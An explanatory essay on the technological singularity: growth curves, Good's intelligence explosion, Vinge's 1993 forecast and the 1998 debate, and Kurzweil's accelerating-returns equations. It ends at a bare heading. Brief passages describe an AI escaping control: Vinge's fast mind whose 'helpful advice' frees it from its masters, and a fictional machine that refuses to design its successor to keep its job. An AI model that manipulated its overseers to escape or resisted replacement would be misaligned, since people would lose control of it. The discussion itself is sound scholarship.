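# The technological singularity: Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts of a break in history

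## What the words mean and who used them before Vinge

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a forecast point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes history so much that past experience stops being a guide. Its best-known form comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, expects human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Neither man started the idea. Vinge quoted two predecessors, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the statistician I. J. Good, who had described rather different things.

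The vocabulary comes from mathematics and physics, where the words have exact meanings, but futurist writers use them more loosely.

### Three kinds of growth

Suppose an economy's output doubles in 100 years. If every later doubling also takes 100 years, the growth is exponential. Ten doublings take 1,000 years and multiply the starting output by 1,024. Output becomes enormous, but it remains finite at any date, and the doublings go on forever.

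Now suppose that the first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. Each doubling takes half the time left before year 200, so infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. The tenth ends about ten weeks before year 200. The twentieth, which brings the quantity to about a million times its starting size, ends less than two hours before. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 200 is its finite-time singularity, the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If the starting amount is 1, the amount after t years is 200/(200 − t), which involves dividing by zero when t = 200.

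The third kind, logistic growth, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its graph is shaped like a stretched S, so it is called an S-curve. Bacteria in a dish grow roughly this way, slowing as their food runs short.

If A is the amount and k is a constant, exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, so the amount grows by the same percentage every year. Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kA², so the percentage rises in proportion to the amount. Logistic growth follows dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C), where C is the ceiling, so the percentage falls towards zero as A approaches C. In the table, all three start at 1 and first double after 100 years (very nearly, in the logistic case), and the logistic ceiling is 1,000.

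| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 199 | 4.0 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 32 | no value | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | no value | 506 |
| 2,000 | about 1 million | no value | 999 |

In year 500, the exponential would be hard to tell from the logistic curve, although the exponential later reaches a million and the logistic only approaches a thousand. The hyperbola is also hard to spot early on. At year 50 it is at 1.33, slightly below the exponential's 1.41. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about which curve a process follows, and a forecaster needs another reason to choose one, usually a claim about what drives the growth.

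### Singularity, event horizon, phase transition

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. The hyperbolic formula above has one at year 200. No real population or economy can be infinite, so a singularity in a growth formula normally means that the formula will fail at some earlier date. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette called singularities "mathematical idealizations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a change of regime. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes the passage. On this reading the infinity is fictitious, but its date may still be informative about when the change will come. That holds only if the formula stays accurate until close to that date, which is in doubt.

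Black holes supply a second image. General relativity gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, which physicists also call a singularity. The event horizon is the boundary around the hole from beyond which no signal returns. Nothing need become infinite there, and a traveller falling into a very large black hole might notice nothing special while crossing the horizon, but people outside cannot observe what happens beyond it. Writers about the future use the horizon as an image for a limit on prediction, and one can believe in such a limit without believing that anything will grow to infinity.

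A phase transition is a change of state, such as freezing or boiling. At most temperatures, cooling water by a degree or two changes it only slightly, but cooling it from just above 0 °C to just below turns it from a liquid into a rigid solid. Iron is a clearer example because a measurable quantity, its magnetisation, changes sharply at a critical point. A magnetised piece loses its magnetism gradually as it warms, then faster and faster, until the magnetisation reaches zero at about 770 °C. Johansen and Sornette had this kind of event in mind when they compared a singularity in a growth curve to a "critical point". The historian Henry Adams had applied the physics of phases to human history long before them.

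### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The first known use of "singularity" for the future of technology is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article about the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped to design early computers. Ulam, a friend of von Neumann's for 25 years, recalls in one sentence a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. This progress, Ulam wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

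That is nearly all anyone knows about the conversation. Ulam gave no date or place and did not name the other speaker, though the setting suggests it was Ulam himself. He put quotation marks around the preceding sentence, von Neumann's remark about science losing its prestige, but not around this one, so later writers who quote von Neumann on the singularity are quoting Ulam's paraphrase. It is also unclear from the grammar whose impression it was that a singularity was approaching.

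Ulam at least kept the wording of the paraphrase the same from first draft to publication. He sent the draft on December 30, 1957, to J. Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. The draft is in the archive file of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), and it already contains the singularity sentence in the same words. Ulam told Oppenheimer that he had written in haste, and he later revised other lines near that sentence.

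Ulam may have meant "essential" in its mathematical sense or only as "fundamental", and the article doesn't make clear which. In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is wilder than the singularity of 1/x, which simply gets larger and larger near zero. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero, and within any distance of that point it comes as close as you like to every complex number. You cannot tell from its nearby values where it is going, so the term, which Ulam and von Neumann both knew, would suit a claim about unpredictability very well. On the next page, Ulam used another term from the same branch of mathematics when he said that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where one knows it, but cannot carry it through a singular point.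 Ulam recalled that von Neumann's forecasts were amazingly correct about the approach and course of the Second World War, but wrong about a calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it.

The sentence is about technical progress in general and does not mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann spent his last years on computers and a theory of automata, and Ulam discussed that work elsewhere in the article but did not connect it with the singularity. Vinge read the sentence the same way. He wrote that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

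### Good's intelligence explosion

Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet already hypothesised and modelled an intelligence explosion. In 1951 the computer pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing expected machines to learn and improve. Good, who had worked with him on early computer designs, focused on machines that design better machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough to do this, an "explosion" would follow.

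Three years later, Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would probably be possible at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" would cost a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He used "explosive" development to mean development far faster than had ever occurred in any science.

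The version that everyone quotes appears in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
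5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good responded to two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. His argument depends heavily on this estimate, because it starts only once a machine is well past human level, and he offered little support for it. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve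 itself, part by part, until nobody would recognise it.

Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, which another writer had estimated at £100,000 million or more. He added that the value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (in 1962 he had guessed 1978), but both dates have passed without one. He also expected it to transform society in "an unimaginable way", which is close to Vinge's later claim about prediction, but he did not develop the idea.

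The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Even if people build an ultraintelligent machine and it designs a better one, an explosion requires the second machine to design a still better third, and so on through many rounds, without the gains dwindling. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee this. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and successive redesigns add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the last, every machine is better than the one before but none ever gets past 120. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that a better designer keeps finding improvements worth making. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, adds this premise in its summary of Good, where smarter machines "spot still further opportunities for improvement".

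The philosopher David Chalmers calls the premise the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats it as a question about returns on investment and illustrates it with a nuclear pile. In a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and the reaction dies away if k is below 1. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. For thinking machines, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

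Yudkowsky gives an argument for each end of the range. For many problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and the easy discoveries are made first. If designing minds is like that, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For the other end, he argues that the evolution of human ancestors apparently did not need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in mental ability. A machine could also use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which human inventors have never been able to do with their brains. Both arguments come from other domains (search problems and natural selection), and Yudkowsky leaves the size of the returns as an open problem, so he claims less than Good did with "unquestionably".

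Even if the premise holds, the explosion need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kendiukhov, an economist, supposes that machine intelligence A grows according to dA/dt = kAⁿ once machines do the designing. If n is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. In his illustration, machines start at a hundredth of human level and double every 18 months. They reach human level after about ten years and take over the designing. With n equal to 2, A then reaches infinity about two years later. If n is exactly 1, growth stays exponential and A never reaches infinity. He also tries an intermediate case, in which the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, so growth is faster than exponential but A is still finite at every date. Good's words do not require infinite growth, although Kendiukhov reads him as anticipating it. Exponential growth would also leave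 human intelligence far behind, and so would a logistic curve if its ceiling were high enough.

In 1962, Good had considered a possible ceiling on what machines could do. They might be fantastically useful for retrieving information and translating languages, yet do most of their work in an uninspired way. In that case, he thought, the main hope for an explosion in science would lie with specially bred men and women. He considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but he left this estimate out when he stated the argument in 1965.

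## Vinge: superhuman intelligence and the end of prediction

Vinge explained why a society transformed by an ultraintelligent machine would be unimaginable, which Good had not done. He argued that if the inventors of the future are more intelligent than we are, we can't foresee what they will invent or how they will live.

In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge traced the idea to a scientific panel in 1982. He realised that if people ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, since "the creative impetus would not be from us". He published the idea in January 1983 in a short column for the magazine *Omni*, writing that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also advised novelists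 that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world remains intelligible.

In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found another way round the problem. Its characters spend a vast stretch of time inside "bobbles", devices that isolate them from the passing of time. Civilisation disappears in the meantime, and the Long Now Foundation describes what happened to everybody else as the central mystery of the series. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the novel implies that the Singularity took place during the gap. Vinge could therefore write about people from before the event and the world it left behind without describing the event itself.

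Vinge made the full argument in his paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, when he was teaching at San Diego State University. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth.

### Four routes

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. People might work so closely with computers that one could reasonably call those people superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

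Vinge thought most people pictured an AI project when they heard the word "superhuman", and he wanted them to take routes that start from human minds as seriously. He used the term Intelligence Amplification for strengthening human minds with machines, and he thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He said a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and research on direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. The internet was advancing faster than any other such project, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity first.

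Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer. But one of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than a human one, which carries millions of years of evolved rivalry.

Vinge took the number of routes as another reason for confidence. Having several routes adds more confidence if they can fail separately. If each of the four has an even chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. But Vinge also said that computers, networks and interfaces all depend in large part on better hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 75%.

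### Thinking faster and thinking better

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be rapid. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. People can try out actions in their heads and discard the bad ones, so we solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that could do this much faster still would, he thought, open a gap as wide as the one between us and the lower animals. It could also create even more intelligent entities, in even less time. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

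He called this an "exponential runaway". Growth by equal percentages at ever shorter intervals is, strictly, faster than exponential, but Vinge gave no growth formula.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running very fast. In his example, you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One of their minutes lasts nearly two years for you, and one of their days more than 2,700 years. He had little doubt that you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

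Strong superhumanity is harder to describe. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's. He expected such minds to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil would fit them badly, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

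Weak superhumanity might be enough for very fast change, but it is less clear that it would end prediction. A community of very fast human minds would invent things at an alarming rate, though we would know a good deal about what its members wanted. The argument that we couldn't foresee even our successors' aims depends on strong superhumanity, about which Vinge could offer little except analogies.

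### The opaque wall

Vinge usually claimed both that change will be very fast and that nobody can foresee it, but either claim could be true without the other. A car's airbag inflates in a small fraction of a second, just as its designers intended. Printing changed Europe over centuries, in ways nobody in 1450 could have foreseen.

Vinge himself later weakened the link between the Singularity and speed. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he contrasted sudden, hard takeoffs with soft ones, which take years and may even leave people arguing about when they began and ended. If a soft takeoff still counts as the Singularity, the definition can't require a sudden transition.

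Vinge supported his claim about prediction mainly with the experience of other science-fiction writers. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, so they might be the first to notice if the future became impossible to work out. Vinge reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations became unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed possible only for post-humans, and now even interplanetary ones did.

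This supports the claim about prediction better than the claim about speed. A novelist can handle fast change by setting the next chapter a century later, but can't easily invent the thoughts of a character far more intelligent than any author.

It is still fairly thin evidence. Vinge was describing the mood of his own profession, and he didn't say how many writers shared it. A novelist also needs characters whom readers can follow and care about, which a forecaster doesn't. Someone might know the size of a future population to within 10% and still be unable to write a good story about it.

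The rest of Vinge's argument is that superhuman minds will be to us roughly what we are to chimpanzees or goldfish, so we can't foresee what they will do, just as goldfish can't foresee what people will do. This follows only if whatever stops goldfish from predicting people would also stop us from predicting superhuman minds.

### The critics of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical improvement of the human condition. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) published a version under the same title in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

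Hanson himself answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and our general languages and sciences of mind let us describe many possible minds, including ones more capable than ours. He thought our view of the future fades gradually, as it always has, rather than ending at a wall. He begged Vinge to disown the word "unknowable" because it was stopping clever people from thinking past a certain point.

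The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the claim that the Singularity is unpredictable from claims about superintelligence and the speed of change, and called it a very strong claim. It implies that we can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, in which case nobody has any reason to try to make the Singularity go well. This is a problem for Vinge, who had compared humanity to people starting an avalanche and hoped that they might choose good initial conditions. Bostrom thought that some things were reasonably predictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. He also thought that a superintelligence would share its makers' values if they avoided serious mistakes, so knowing who the makers will be would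 help predict the future.

Natural selection provides a similar basis for prediction, because agents that fail to survive and reproduce disappear however intelligent they are. Hal Finney thought that Hanson's reasoning from selection might still work (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He also used the comparison with animals to argue against Vinge. Insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that often works on us. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people with nets, and fleas and cockroaches thrive around us. We might likewise predict a few simple things about post-humans without following their thoughts.

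Finney's example is only partly reassuring, because a cockroach's instincts help it escape a descending shoe but don't prepare it for insecticide or the demolition of the building. Some human predictions may likewise hold true after the Singularity but leave out whatever matters most to humans.

Physics gives the firmest limits on future machines. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that predicting something only means judging some futures more likely than others. If signals can't travel faster than light, a superintelligence can't send them faster either. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device for copying unknown quantum states, and the proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on future machines long before anyone builds them. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't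 sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions.

The critics also attacked the claim about speed. Hanson observed that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they pass some threshold. Max More, a leading Extropian, argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". In a 2004 talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the novelist Bruce Sterling made the related point that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks hadn't.

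In his comments on the critics, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that the scenarios in his replies were inconsistent with one another but considered this natural for scenarios. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge, though he still liked the word "unknowable", mostly did not mean it literally.

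Vinge then wrote that his two statements did not specify or restrict the form of the post-human world at all, and Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were separate matters that he was unwilling to defend. This may be a little harsh, since Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, had told the list beforehand that Vinge's replies might be slow or brief because he was teaching.

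Michael Lorrey suggested that "horizon" was a better image than "singularity", because people whose intelligence grows will see further ahead and so never reach the Singularity. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it as a horizon. He kept "singularity" partly because he expected a change too large for the human mind to adapt to, and partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person continues on the other side. He compared this to calling a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, which one could do, though he thought the change was too great for that description to fit.

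Vinge's restated claim is much easier to defend than his earlier image of an opaque wall. Under it, we can still rule out some futures by physics and guess at others from competition or the builders' values. But it is also vaguer, because neither side proposed a way to tell when progress has become "qualitatively" harder to understand than radio would have been for people in 1800.

### Why it would come, and why by 2030

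Vinge did not think anyone could stop the singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote in 1993, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade one would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model.

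This argument is persuasive about small steps, when each brings an advantage and none is obviously fatal. It is less persuasive about a last step that every party recognises as a disaster even for the winner, because no one would then gain by being first. Vinge's argument works only if the dangerous step looks like the ones before it. He did think the event would probably surprise even the researchers, while they were "just tweaking some parameters".

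Vinge based his date largely on computer hardware, whose power had followed what he called an amazingly steady curve for decades. From this trend, he expected in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for promising success in thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge then gave the wider window of 2005 to 2030, using fixed dates that couldn't keep moving later.

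You can predict a date from a hardware trend only if you know how much hardware is enough. Vinge took his estimates of the brain's computing power from a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a common assumption, that gap would close around 2007. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case the machines might be behind by a factor of ten billion. At the same rate, that gap would close around 2042.

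Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is close to the majority's range but does not follow from it. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, and the software takes longer still, a date after 2030 would not be surprising. He also attached no probability to either end of the window, which is best read as one well-informed person's judgement, based mainly on the hardware trend.

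### Signs that no Singularity is coming

Vinge also said what he would expect to see if he were wrong. The brain might be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992, or the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines can't practically have minds. In either case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent predicted in 1969.

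Vinge expected that if the Singularity was approaching, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused real technological unemployment. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

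Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously over time. In the 1998 debate, he ranked the scenarios as if he were betting on them. He put a very hard takeoff from widely distributed computing devices first, and a future with no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software, second. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he developed that second possibility into a detailed scenario, the "Age of Failed Dreams".

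The scenario begins with increasingly spectacular failures in software projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware. A bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system, for example, might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same moment. Customers then lose interest in hardware that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down their improvements. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, stops holding even though engineers may have hit no physical barrier. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly for want of better computers. By 2040, the Singularity has still not happened, and the nerds who expected it are living in old people's homes.

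In 1993 Vinge expected hardware to stall because designers couldn't cope with its complexity. In 2007 he blamed falling demand instead. In both scenarios the underlying problem is a failure to manage complexity, so neither would have come true if chips stopped improving because of a physical limit while software kept getting better.

Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and Brand, in *Vernor Vinge*, reports that he expected it within the next few decades. He also still used the strong language that Hanson had begged him to give up. He said that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which makes long-term planning impractical almost by definition. Yet in the same talk he guessed that space settlement would probably matter after a Singularity too. And when asked how long machines would be clever enough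 to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us, he answered "About four hours", according to the Long Now Foundation (2007).

Vinge was not confident that civilisation would last if the Singularity failed to arrive. He described a possible golden age in which the population declines peacefully and everyone has a high standard of living, but he found repeated cycles of disaster and recovery much more plausible, and he feared a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. He thought humanity's best hope of long-term survival would then be self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. In February 2008 he added a note answering the objection that people should clean up this planet first. He wrote that anyone willing to bet human survival on the kindness of "Mother Earth" must be ignoring what twentieth-century science had discovered about nature.

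## Kurzweil: accelerating returns and the date 2045

Vinge took his date from the hardware trend and then used his judgement to widen it into a range. Ray Kurzweil's forecast is much easier to check because he tried to calculate the date, using a formula for the falling price of computation and an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

Kurzweil came to the subject as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls deciding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so he began to model how fast the technologies around them were improving. During the 1990s he collected data on computing and other information technologies and developed a theory to explain the trends. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described how people might live once human and machine thinking had blurred together. On the jacket of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*,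 the publisher traces his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 to his 1999 and 2005 books.

### Why progress should speed up

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because the products of each stage are used to build the next. His main example is computers. In a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computer workstations that worked out many details of the next design.

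In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) added a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew to match.

One objection to extrapolating exponential trends is that they end when resources run out, as when rabbits in Australia run short of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that any single method, or "paradigm", levels off in an S-curve, but he argues that a new paradigm then takes over, so that successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. In computing he counts five paradigms so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's Law, which belongs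 to the fifth, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it.

The best evidence for this is a chart of 49 calculating machines, beginning with those used in the 1890 US census. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second each could do for $1,000, in constant dollars. The trend continued through four changes in the underlying technology and got steeper. Performance for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The trend is older than chips, so pointing out that chips can't shrink forever is not enough to refute it.

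Kurzweil accepts that physics ultimately limits computing power, but he thinks the limit is a long way off. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil's own estimate for a human brain is about 10¹⁶. The gap leaves plenty of room for growth, but it doesn't show that engineers will find each new paradigm on time. Kurzweil expects them to because they have done so four times before.

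Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That total counts each decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. The bigger problem is that a "year of progress" is harder to measure than the price of a computer. Kurzweil uses the time between major innovations, which depends on which milestones people choose.

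### The equations

In an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil sets out his growth model. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The letters c₁, c₂ and so on are constants. He begins with two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge (W), and the second makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), is ordinary exponential growth.

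He then adds the money. Let N be the resources that people devote to computation, and suppose that N also grows exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is now W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)). This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so W is still finite at every date. The 2001 essay contains an earlier version, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which Kurzweil mistakenly calls a double exponential. Its two exponents multiply to give t², so V eventually falls far behind a true double exponential. The 2005 version corrects the mistake.

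Other assumptions produce a mathematical singularity. If dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1, then W is proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a − 1)), so it grows hyperbolically and approaches infinity as t approaches T. Kurzweil rejects this model because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential. He prefers to add a network effect, in which the value of knowledge rises slightly faster than its amount.

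| Assumption | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power | dW/dt = kW | Exponential |
| The same, with exponentially growing resources | dW/dt = ke^(ct)W | Double exponential |
| Knowledge has a network effect | dW/dt = W + W ln W | Double exponential |
| Growth depends on a power of W above 1 | dW/dt = W^a | Infinite at a definite date |
| Growth depends exponentially on W | dW/dt = C^W, with C above 1 | Infinite at a definite date |

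Kurzweil gives W = exp(e^t) as the solution in the third row. The exact solution is W = exp(e^t − 1), which is smaller by a constant factor but has the same kind of growth.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption, V = c₁W. Kurzweil calls it conservative because he thinks innovations multiply one another's effects. If one halves the cost of a calculation and another halves it again, the cost falls to a quarter. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed instead that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W. If people work at a steady pace without help from computers, then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's Law. If computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

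Kurzweil avoids an infinity partly by choosing an assumption that he thinks understates the effect of innovation. Moravec's first case is also a problem for Kurzweil, since it produces exponential growth without any feedback from computers. A steady fall in the price of computation is therefore weak evidence that computers are speeding up their own development. An accelerating fall would be better evidence, though rising budgets could cause that too.

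For his dates Kurzweil uses a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The formula gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for 1900, or about one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. A forecast for 2045 therefore requires computing to improve considerably faster than it ever had by the time Kurzweil fitted the curve.

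### The six epochs

Kurzweil treats the growth of computing as part of a longer history, which he divides into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed. The first epoch is physics and chemistry, in which the structure of atoms and molecules holds information. The second is biology, in which DNA holds it. The third is brains, and the fourth is technology, in which hardware and software hold it. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

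Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next, as when DNA built brains and brains built technology. Progress is also faster in each epoch than in the last. Kurzweil notes that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, whereas people were doubling the power of computers roughly every year. He supports his claim that progress accelerates with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, but critics have disputed how he chose them.

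In Kurzweil's scheme, the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, so he sees it as people merging with machines rather than being replaced by them. He insists that the resulting civilisation will still be human, even though most of its intelligence will be nonbiological. The epochs help explain this view, but he does not use them to calculate 2045, so it is possible to accept either the scheme or the date without the other.

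### Human-level AI by 2029

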